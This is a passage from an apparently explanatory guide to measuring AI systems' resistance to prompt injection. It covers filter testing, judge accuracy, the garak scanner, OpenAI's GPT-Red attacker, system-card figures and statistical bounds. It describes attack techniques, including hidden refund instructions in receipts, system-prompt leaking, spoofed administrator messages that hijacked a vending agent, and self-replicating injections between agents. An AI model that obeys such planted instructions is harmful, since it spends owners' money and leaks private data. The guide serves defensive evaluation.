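The figure for Mythos Preview without safeguards is one success out of 148, and the other percentages also fit a total of 148. For Opus 4.6, they correspond to 119 successes without safeguards, which looks very unsafe, and 11 with them, which looks fairly safe. The right-hand column applies to people who use Anthropic's browser product, and the middle column applies to companies that put the model into their own browser agents without those safeguards.

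Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to measure the underlying model and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public gets, and notes in its Fable 5.1 card which one it used.

### Recording what stopped an attack

A test of the complete assistant should record which component stopped each attack. Suppose the retailer's engineers upload 200 receipts with hidden refund instructions and get these results:

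| What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The input filter blocked the receipt | 130 |
| The model read the receipt and ignored the instruction | 50 |
| The model requested the refund, but the refund service rejected it | 14 |
| The refund went through | 6 |

The attack success rate is only 3%, but the model requested refunds for 20 of the 70 receipts it read, or 29%. The low overall rate depends heavily on the input filter. If the retailer switched to a cheaper filter that blocked half as many receipts, 135 would reach the model and, at the same rates, about 12 refunds would go through instead of six.

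That estimate is rough because the receipts the first filter blocked may have been cruder than the others, and the model might have ignored more of them. The engineers can check by turning off the filter on the test server and sending all 200 receipts again.

The log also shows that the output filter stopped nothing, because it checks only the messages that the assistant writes to customers, and a refund request goes to a tool. An engineer who saw only the 3% might have assumed that both filters were contributing.

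To make such a table, the engineers need each component to log its decision under the same attempt number. The final reply doesn't show which component refused, since "Sorry, I can't help with that" could come from the model or from a filter. The log should also mark attempts that failed because of technical faults, such as a server timeout. If the engineers count timeouts as successful defences, an unreliable server will make the assistant look more secure than it is.

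### Testing a guardrail by itself

The engineers can also test a filter without the model behind it. They send it a collection of harmful and harmless items, record whether it blocks or passes each one, and calculate how often it passes harmful items and how often it blocks harmless ones. This is faster and cheaper than testing the whole assistant, and any error clearly comes from the filter.

If the input filter blocks 460 of 500 doctored receipts and 100 of 5,000 genuine ones, its false negative rate is 8% and its false positive rate is 2%. When customers upload 10,000 genuine receipts a day, the filter will block about 200 of them, adding to the complaints the retailer built the assistant to handle.

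Blocking everything would reduce the false negative rate to zero but make the assistant unusable. Many filters score each item and block anything above a threshold, so the engineers can trade one kind of error for the other. They need both the false negative and false positive rates to choose a sensible threshold.

The harmless items should include some that look suspicious. A customer might write "please ignore my last message, I found the receipt", which shares several words with a common type of prompt injection. A test set of simple questions about opening hours would not show whether the filter blocks such messages.

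In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) tested LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff, three open-source detectors of prompt injection. They concentrated on prompt leaking, in which an attacker tries to make a model reveal its system prompt. They built a chat application that could read documents and wrote attacks against it. The final test set had 1,000 legitimate prompts and 11,000 malicious ones, 1,000 for each of 11 techniques or combinations of techniques.

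The researchers kept only attacks that worked on their application. This is a good design because otherwise some of the prompts a detector missed would have been harmless.

The detectors use several methods:

- A classifier, trained on examples, gives each prompt a score for how likely it is to be malicious.
- A general language model receives instructions to act as a security analyst and judge the prompt.
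- A similarity search compares the prompt with a stored collection of known attacks.
- A canary check puts a unique word in the system prompt and looks for the word in the model's response, where it would indicate a leak.

Gakh and Bahsi concluded that Vigil was best for users who need very few false positives, and Rebuff was best for average needs. The canary checks in both tools were ineffective as implemented, and the researchers proposed improvements. They tested software from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may be out of date.

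A combined score such as F1 also depends on the mix of prompts in the test. A detector that blocked all 12,000 prompts in Gakh and Bahsi's test would catch all 11,000 attacks and raise 1,000 false alarms, for an F1 score of about 96%. With 1,000 attacks and 11,000 legitimate prompts, which is closer to ordinary traffic, the same detector would score about 15%. Gakh and Bahsi also measured the false positive rate, which would be 100% with either mix and would show that the detector is useless.

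Developers of the largest models make the same trade-off. Anthropic says the filters on Fable 5.1 will still block some harmless requests about cybersecurity, because the model is more capable in that area and the company wanted a wider safety margin. At release, these filters raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

A filter that does well when tested alone can still fail in the product. The retailer's input filter might check chat messages but never receive the text that the assistant extracts from a photographed receipt. Only a test of the complete assistant would reveal this failure, so the engineers need to test the filter both alone and as part of the assistant.

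### From fixed lists to attackers that adapt

The simplest dynamic scan sends a fixed list of attacks. It takes few resources to run, and two products that receive the same list are easy to compare. But developers can train a model on well-known attacks, and the model may then resist the list without being much more secure. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise defences built on fixed collections of attacks for fitting known patterns too closely.

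A more realistic attack can take several turns. A customer who wants an undeserved refund probably won't give up after one message, and a model that refuses a direct request may gradually come to comply. Dheekonda and colleagues list several published methods that automate such attacks. In some, an attacking model reads the target's reply and rewrites its prompt. Others try several versions of the prompt at once and drop the least promising.

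In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from seeing its earlier results. They gave a language model a fixed number of tries at making another model break its instructions. In one condition the tries were independent, and in the other the attacker could read what had happened and revise its attack. The attacker succeeded more often when it could revise, and this advantage grew with the number of tries allowed.

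Wallace and colleagues counted a test case as a success if at least one attack on it worked. This measure differs from the share of all attempts that succeed. If an attacker makes ten attempts on each of ten cases and only the last attempt on each case works, its success rate is 100% by the first measure and 10% by the second. An engineer who compares two scanners' scores should check which measure each scanner uses.

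Software can also plan the test. Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode have built an agent that does this. A tester describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scorers. It then runs the attacks and writes a report. The tester can then ask it, for example, to try a different method or concentrate on the attacks that partly worked.

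In a case study, the agent attacked Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, and about 85% of its attacks succeeded. The researchers wrote no code for the test. They say the agent reduces weeks of work to hours. That is plausible for the programming, but Dreadnode sells security tools and has an interest in the claim. The model was tested without a company's own filters or tools, so the 85% figure is weak evidence of how a finished product would perform. The agent also grades the severity of its own findings, so somebody should read the responses behind the most serious findings before the company acts on them.

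### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Dreadnode's agent chooses among existing attacks, but OpenAI went further and trained a model to invent new ones. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes an attacker trained through reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the browser agent of ChatGPT Atlas. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a larger and more general attacker of this kind, which it uses internally and keeps separate from the models it releases.

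GPT-Red learned through self-play, a form of training in which two sides compete and both improve. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and its opponents were a varied group of other models, called defenders. Each round of training went roughly as follows:

1. The training software picked a defender and gave it an ordinary task, such as answering a question with the help of a web search.
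2. The software chose one place that GPT-Red could edit, such as a single search result, and a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address. The data was simulated.
3. GPT-Red wrote an attack, tried it on the defender, read what happened and revised it.
4. GPT-Red submitted a final version. If automatic checks found that the attack broke the rules, GPT-Red earned no reward.
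5. The software put the final attack in place and let the defender continue its task.
6. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earned one if it resisted and also completed the task.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusted both models in the direction of their rewards.

The rules in step 4 keep the attacks realistic. Someone who attacks a real agent might control one web page that it visits, but not the search engine or the user's instructions. An attacker that could edit anything would learn tricks that are useless outside the training software. GPT-Red still had some advantages over most real attackers, because it could often see the defender's complete record of actions and the probability the defender assigned to each token.

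The defender's reward prevents a cheap solution. A defender that refused every task would be impossible to trick, but it would also earn nothing.

Using many defenders was important because in early experiments with only one, GPT-Red's predecessors often settled on a narrow type of attack. The researchers then trained an attacker against nine defenders and tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses.

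The researchers also ran a smaller experiment to see whether it was worth training the attacker. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: an ordinary language model, the same kind of model that could test its attacks first, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defenders that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most resistant to attacks they had not seen.

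This approach is far beyond the retailer's budget. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent main models.

### How strong GPT-Red is

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human contestants did so in 13%. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

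Part of that gap comes from being able to practise on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them. With the same kind of access, GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues warn that people may find types of attack that GPT-Red would not consider, so the result does not show that GPT-Red is better than human testers in general.

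GPT-Red also attacked a real product, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent called Vendy. The agent, built by the company Andon Labs, talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation on which to practise, and had three goals:

- reduce the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed
- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50
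- cancel another customer's order.

It achieved all three on the real machine. The attack worked partly because a message falsely appeared to come from an administrator. Like the retailer's assistant, Vendy talks to strangers and can spend its owner's money. A sensible defence for both is to have ordinary software check who sent a message, so that the check never depends on the model. OpenAI says that it reported the weaknesses and that new safeguards were being tested.

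In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent reveal private data in ten scenarios, and could apply lessons from one scenario to the next. Both did well on the easier scenarios, but only GPT-Red kept making progress after that. This suggests that companies that cannot train their own attacker may still be able to find a product's obvious weaknesses with an ordinary model.

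### What changed in the models trained against it

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to produce training material. It added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6 and then measured how well the new model resisted them. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had contributed to training since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or since GPT-5.3, according to OpenAI's announcement.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
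|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red in the copy of the public competition | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the public competition | None succeeded |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% succeeded, against 94.8% for GPT-5.1 |
| Strong attacks and types of task kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% succeeded |

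The most striking figure, 0.05% or one attack in 2,000, appears in OpenAI's announcement, but the last row of the table shows much worse results for the same model. To get those results, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some sets of tasks, and all agentic coding, out of the training. Some of the remaining failures may be errors in the tests, because Wallace and colleagues say that ambiguous cases and mistaken labels sometimes make a perfect score impossible. In the human-written attacks, the judge also recorded one success that turned out on inspection to be a failure.

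The 84% for GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found at least one working attack, while the result of under 4% for GPT-5.6 is an average over attempts. The two figures therefore don't show that GPT-5.6 is more than twenty times as secure. The researchers also left out the filters that protect OpenAI's products, so both rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve against ChatGPT.

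A model can become harder to attack just by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. To check for this, OpenAI tested the model's ordinary ability and how often it refused unnecessarily, and reports that neither got worse. That makes the improvement more convincing, though the announcement gives no figures for these tests.

GPT-Red had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and requests for forbidden content, so the results are weaker evidence about those. Its successors may also find attacks that GPT-5.6 has never faced. OpenAI says it discovered new threats as it scaled up the training. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed one such threat on 25 September, prompt injections that spread between agents in a simulation. The agents copied the injected text into their own emails and files, where other agents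 could read it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models to resist such attacks.

A scan that sends one attack and reads one reply would not detect this kind of spread. If the retailer's assistant saves summaries of complaints for another agent to read, the engineers should test the two together and check whether text injected through a receipt appears in the summaries. Cross also relays outside commentators' advice to limit which agents can write and send things, which would contain the damage even if the models remained vulnerable.

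### Prompt injection in system cards

Companies that buy access to a model usually can't repeat the developer's tests, so they rely on the system card. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, has a section on prompt injection in agents. It covers tests by outside red teams, then coding, computer use and browser use separately. This helps buyers because a company that wants a coding assistant has little use for a browser score.

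Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. It earlier reported that Mythos 5 had the best result to date on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. These results show that robustness is improving, but a buyer also needs to know the attack success rate, the number of tries per attack and whether the safeguards were on.

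The notes on the Mythos Preview card give results from tests of computer use with one try per attack. About 0.4% of attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded. For Opus 4.6, the rate was 17.8% with extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting) and 20% without it. This level of detail lets readers see that the choice of model mattered far more than the thinking setting.

A newer model can do better than earlier ones on some security tests and worse on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. But in tests of coding and computer use without the usual production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared, though it helped with legitimate security work most often.

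The card for Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists prompt injection under the same section number as the Fable 5.1 card, so readers can easily find and compare the two sets of results.

Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 tests itself, and OpenAI trained both GPT-Red and the model it was used to test. Developers have access that outsiders lack, but they choose which attacks to run and which results to put in the summary. Even a completely fair card would describe the developer's tools and filters, not the retailer's. If the retailer replaced its open-weight model with Claude or GPT-5.6, its engineers would still have to upload their 200 doctored receipts and check the refund log.

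## How far a dynamic scan's score can be trusted

The retailer's engineers can read the refund log to see whether a doctored receipt worked, but an attempt to extract the assistant's confidential instructions leaves no such record. The score for such attacks therefore depends on the judge as well as on the assistant. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, make this explicit by putting the judge into the formula for the attack success rate:

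attack success rate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

N is the number of attempts, xᵢ is one attack, and M(xᵢ) is the model's response to it. E is the judge, which scores each pair of attack and response 1 for success or 0 for failure, and Σ adds up the scores.

### Ten responses and three judges

Suppose the engineers make ten attempts to extract the assistant's confidential refund rules and pass the replies to three judges. A phrase judge counts an attempt as successful unless the reply contains a stock refusal such as "I can't". A language-model judge checks whether the reply discloses a real rule. An exact-text judge checks whether the reply contains a sentence copied from the system prompt.

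| Attempts | The assistant's reply | Successes: phrase judge | Successes: language-model judge | Successes: exact-text judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | "I can't help with that" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6 | Changes the subject to the customer's order | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Invents a rule that does not exist | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Describes the real $100 limit in new words | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | Begins "I can't share that", then describes the limit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
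| 10 | Quotes the system prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 50% | 30% | 10% |

The replies are the same in all three columns, but the scores are 50%, 30% and 10%. The retailer wants to keep the limit secret, so the language-model judge is the most useful here. The exact-text judge would suit a company that worried only about word-for-word copying.

The phrase judge's score and the language-model judge's score differ by 20 points, but the judges disagree about four of the ten replies (5, 6, 7 and 9). Three disagreements raise the phrase judge's score and one lowers it, so they partly cancel out. Two judges could even give the same score while disagreeing about which attacks worked, and an engineer who relied on the mistaken judge would try to fix the wrong weaknesses.

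### Replacing the judges in garak

Erez and colleagues at Fujitsu changed the judge in a real scan. They used version 0.13.2 of garak, in which 82% of the built-in detectors follow fixed rules, such as searching for a phrase. The scan sent up to 100 prompts in each of 25 attack categories to Mistral-Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The researchers ran it three times, with the temperature at zero to keep the models' answers as consistent as possible, and collected about 23,000 responses.

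Two judges then labelled the responses. One was garak's usual detector for the category, and the other was Grok 4.1, a language model from xAI, which was given general instructions for recognising a successful attack. The researchers treated a category as unreliable if the judges disagreed about more than 5% of its responses. Of the 25 categories, 22 were unreliable by that standard, and in six the judges disagreed about more than half of the responses. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category.

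When the judges disagree, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. For the 22 unreliable categories, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the responses again without seeing the earlier verdicts, and used its labels as the reference. On average, garak's detectors matched the reference 72% of the time, and Grok 89%.

| garak category | garak's detectors | Grok 4.1 |
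|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2% | 94% |
| MalwareGen | 21% | 95% |
| Topic | 51% | 60% |
| Leak Replay | 88% | 79% |
| Average of 22 categories | 72% | 89% |

In the Misleading category, 98% of the verdicts from garak's detectors were wrong. In four categories, including Leak Replay, the detectors did better than Grok. Neither judge did well on Topic, which tests whether a model will discuss controversial subjects. Erez and colleagues suggest that when both judges do badly, the definition of success may be unclear and the attack may need rewriting or removing.

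The paper proposes replacing garak's detectors only where another judge does better. Replacing the few detectors where the switch helped most raised average accuracy to about 82% and added $0.15 to a scan that cost roughly $15. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 detectors replaced and fell slightly, to 89.3%, with all 22 replaced. A majority vote of three language models reached 88.1%, less than Grok alone, because the other two models were less accurate.

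All these percentages measure agreement with GPT-5.2, which can also be wrong. The paper's first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.2 counted ten failed attacks as successes and missed four real successes.

The human check supports the main finding, because a reference that is right about 93% of the time is accurate enough to reliably distinguish a 72% judge from an 89% one. But the check can't settle whether Grok is really better than the majority vote. The 200 responses covered 25 categories, about eight each, so they are weak evidence about any single category. Since only one person labelled them, nobody knows how often two people would have disagreed.

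Erez and colleagues also estimate that the choice of judge could move a category's score by up to 33 points in either direction. They base this on how often Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, so a score would move that far only if every disagreement went the same way. In the invented example, two judges disagreed about 40% of the replies, but the score moved by only 20 points. The maximum may also be higher than 33 points, because Grok matched GPT-5.2 on only 60% of the Topic responses, for which the same method gives about 40 points either way.

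The ranges were similar for all three models and depended mainly on the type of attack. An engineer who runs garak with the same judge could therefore use the ranges as a rough guide to which parts of the report to check by hand.

### Judges that make different mistakes on different models

An inaccurate judge might still be good enough for comparing two models if it made the same mistakes on both. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why this is unsafe to assume. In the terms used here, their formula for the average score is:

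expected score = (1 − false negative rate) × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

The true rate is the share of attacks that really succeed, and the two error rates are the judge's.

In the paper's example, attacks on two models each succeed half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's responses. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. This would happen if the judge missed 24% of the successes and counted 16% of the failures as successes on the first model, but missed 10% and wrongly counted 30% on the second. A buyer comparing these scores would choose the first model, although the difference comes entirely from the judge's errors.

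Something like this has happened with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers whose judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models.

As with scans for rare malware, false positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge misses 10% of the successes and counts 5% of the failures as successes, the expected score is 5.85%. About 85% of the recorded successes would be failed attacks. As a model gets better at resisting attacks, false positives make up a larger share of its score.

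When a scan records only a few successes, an engineer can read them all. That removes the false positives but not the false negatives, so the engineer should also read a random sample of the recorded failures. With estimates of both error rates, it's possible to work backwards to the true rate:

true rate = (score − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

For the model that scored 46%, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (1 − 0.24 − 0.16) = 0.5, the correct rate. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's error rates, so Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to measure and publish those rates separately for each model and attack method.

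### How the choice of attacks changes the score

A badly chosen set of attacks can make a scan's score misleading even if the judge is perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large earlier study and found that some were ordinary questions, such as how to get the most out of adult dating apps. The earlier study had reported an attack success rate of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one of the ten requests in that category. They considered seven borderline and two fine. A model that answered all ten would look very insecure, even though most of its answers might not break the policy.

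An attack's success rate also depends on the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined another study, which reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. But the new method was counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a request was harmful, while the older method had only one response per request. In their own experiments, Chouldechova and colleagues found that plain requests, repeated many times, could rival published attack methods when scored this way.

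Two systems with the same single-try score can also differ greatly when the attacker tries again. Suppose 20 of the retailer's 100 receipt designs always fool one version of the assistant and the other 80 never do, while every design fools another version 20% of the time. Both versions score 20% on single tries. With ten tries per design, the first still scores 20%, but the second scores about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The first is also easier to fix, because the engineers can study the 20 designs that work.

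### Single prompts and conversations

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report for Cisco, tested 15 closed models with two kinds of attack. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The models also faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks between them, in which the attacker could adapt to earlier replies. These are some of the results:

| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, multi-turn attacks |
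|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

For eight of the 15 models, the two rates were more than 15 points apart. Five of these did worse in conversations and three did better. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts. In conversations, however, attacks succeeded least often against Nova 2 Lite and second most often against Gemini 3 Pro, out of all 15 models.

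Oddly, Amazon's models did much better against an attacker who could adapt. This may be because the two tests differed in more than length. Cisco's team chose to include prompts with high success rates in its collection, and the multi-turn attacks used their own strategies, such as role-play. Conley and Chang present the results as a comparison and do not claim that extra turns caused the differences. The results are still good evidence that a score from one kind of attack can't replace a score from the other.

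The multi-turn rates are less precise than the number of attacks suggests. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, but these came from only about 97 conversations, and attacks in the same conversation are likely to succeed or fail together. For GPT-5.4, the 95% margin of error is about four points if all the attacks are independent and about nine points if only the conversations are independent. Neither margin could explain Gemini 3 Pro's 55-point rise. But six models had multi-turn rates between 11% and 14%, and their order could easily change in a second test.

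The breakdown by topic is even less reliable. Most combinations of a model and a topic had five attacks, so one more successful attack would raise the success rate by 20 percentage points. Conley and Chang warn against treating these figures as stable.

They also reused the success labels from Cisco's testing process rather than judging the responses again. Without the judge's error rates for each model, we can't tell how much of any difference comes from the judge. Cisco also sells AI security products. The report gives the retailer a reason to include conversations in its own scan and to record settings such as reasoning mode. But because the tests were of bare models, they don't predict how well the finished assistant will do.

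### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A multi-turn attack adapts to the conversation, but a determined attacker can also adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

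A low score on a fixed list may therefore mean that the system is secure or that the attacks are weak. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to tell the two apart using the difference between how often a test breaks an insecure system and how often it breaks a secure one.

Suppose a test breaks 90% of insecure systems and 10% of secure ones. A secure system is then nine times as likely as an insecure one to withstand the test (90% against 10%). If the test breaks 90% of insecure systems and 85% of secure ones, a secure system is only 1.5 times as likely to withstand it (15% against 10%).

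Kaur recommends a positive control, a test on a system with a known weakness, to estimate how often a test breaks insecure systems. The retailer could make a copy of the assistant that obeys instructions in receipts and run the scan on it. If the scan reports no problem with the copy, a clean result for the real assistant is no evidence that it is secure. Kaur says that AI developers often build such reference models but almost never publish how well their tests do on them.

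### What a score of zero means

After some fixes, the retailer's engineers upload 200 doctored receipts again and none of them gets a refund. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

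Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. For 200 receipts, the bound is about 1.5%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the engineers would need almost 3,000 independent attacks with no successes. Kaur calculates that a model with a true rate of 0.1% would get a perfect result on a 520-prompt benchmark 59% of the time.

The attacks also have to be independent, and the retailer's may not be. If the engineers produced the 200 receipts by changing the names and amounts in 20 designs, an assistant that resists one receipt will probably resist the other nine with the same design. Counting each design once gives an upper bound of about 14%.

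Testers sometimes leave it unclear what they counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The testers had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number that were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience than the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response.

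### A coding agent with no recorded failures

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 indirect prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a separate classifier checks each of its actions and blocks risky ones, so the user does not have to approve every step. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run the test with injections that Anthropic had not seen. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data.

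If all 720 runs on a model are independent, the 95% upper bound is about 0.4%. If ten runs of a scenario give no more information than one, the bound is about 4%. Kaur uses a standard approximation for cases in between:

effective number of attempts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a scenario, ranging from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

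| ρ | Effective number of attempts | Approximate 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

Nobody can estimate ρ from a test in which every run had the same result. But the same attack on the same model will often end the same way, so 0.4% is probably too optimistic. For the same reason, when the retailer runs its own scan, the engineers will usually learn more from ten new receipt designs than from ten more uploads of an old one.

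The zero is also weak evidence about auto mode itself, because auto mode had very little to block. Anthropic reports that with auto mode's checks switched off, an average of 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against its latest models. For three models with 720 attempts each, that is about two successes out of 2,160.

Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were not adapted to the models in the test or to auto mode. Even so, 19% of them succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in the coding agent Codex with full access, and 5.8% succeeded with Codex's own automatic review. This is a partial positive control, since it shows that the attacks could break a capable agent, but not that they were well suited to breaking Claude.

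Auto mode did worse in other tests in the same report. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, it failed to block 11% of the dangerous commands, while the testers themselves approved 86%. These tests measured the classifier after a harmful action had been proposed, whereas the attacks in Trajectory Labs' test first had to fool the model. Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that users still review important changes to live systems.

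*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, September 2026) reported that an independent researcher had succeeded in 60–80% of attempts, with only five attempts for each of three variants.

This is compatible with the earlier result of zero successes. Both upper bounds, 0.4% and 4%, apply to attacks like the 72 that Trajectory Labs chose. As Kaur points out, a clean result on one set of attacks places no limit on the success rate of a different set unless there is a reason to think the two are alike. Attackers have a strong reason to look for different attacks. One reproducible success also proves that the weakness exists, however many other attacks fail.

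### Different scores for the newest models

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from November 2026, tests newer models on long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits when models look vulnerable, and it advertises the benchmark's high attack success rates as an advantage over other tests. The benchmark's attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against xAI's older Grok 4.5.

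The published percentages all fit a total of 210 attempts, so Gemini's 2.4% would be five successes. PromptArmor gives 95% margins of error of 3.8 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.2 for Fable 5.2, so the difference between those two models could be chance. If the 210 attempts are repeated runs of a smaller number of tasks, the real uncertainty is larger than these margins.

Two older models appear in both PromptArmor's benchmark and Trajectory Labs' test, and their scores are very different:

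| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, automatic checks on | 0% | 5.8% |
| Trajectory Labs, automatic checks off | 0.09% (average for Anthropic's latest models) | 19.0% |
| PromptArmor | 10.0% | 33.3% |

The tests used different attacks, tasks and software around the models. PromptArmor also ran every model at medium reasoning effort, while Trajectory Labs ran Claude at high effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at the maximum. In both tests, Opus 5 was harder to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a buyer can give that agreement some weight. But the tests' estimates of how often attacks on Opus 5 succeed differ widely, from almost never in one to one time in ten in the other.

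## Version-controlled baselines and what a change in the score means

Two tests can give the same model very different scores, so the retailer's engineers can't judge an update by comparing results from different tests. They need a baseline, which keeps the test the same so that only the product changes.

### What a baseline contains

The retailer's baseline uses 400 doctored receipts, each with its own design, and 400 genuine ones. To repeat the test in six months' time, the engineers will need a record of everything that could affect the score:

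| What to record | The retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| Model | A hash of the weights and chat template (for a hosted model, the supplier's dated version name) |
| System instructions | The full text of the system prompt |
| Tools and permissions | The refund tool and its $100 limit |
| Guardrails | The version and blocking threshold of each filter |
| Attack set | All 800 receipts |
| Judge | The rule that reads the refund log, and the version and instructions of any model that judges replies |
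| Sampling settings | Temperature, maximum reply length and reasoning effort |
| Runs | One upload per receipt, with the date |
| Results | The outcome and full log of every attempt |

A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and customers use it over the internet. The retailer runs its own model, so it can identify the exact weights by their hash.

An entry missing from a baseline can hide the cause of a problem. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, to make it less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction made the agent's code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the model's weights had not changed. A baseline that listed only the model version would have been the same before and after the instruction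 was added.

The engineers should keep the baseline under version control, using software such as Git to save every version of the files and record who changed what, when and why. They should also review changes to the test as carefully as changes to the product. Suppose 22 of the 400 doctored receipts get a refund, and an engineer deletes eight of those 22 because they look unrealistic. The attack success rate falls from 5.5% to 3.6% (14 of 392), although the assistant is as easy to trick as before. The engineer may be right about the eight receipts, but a second person should approve the deletion.

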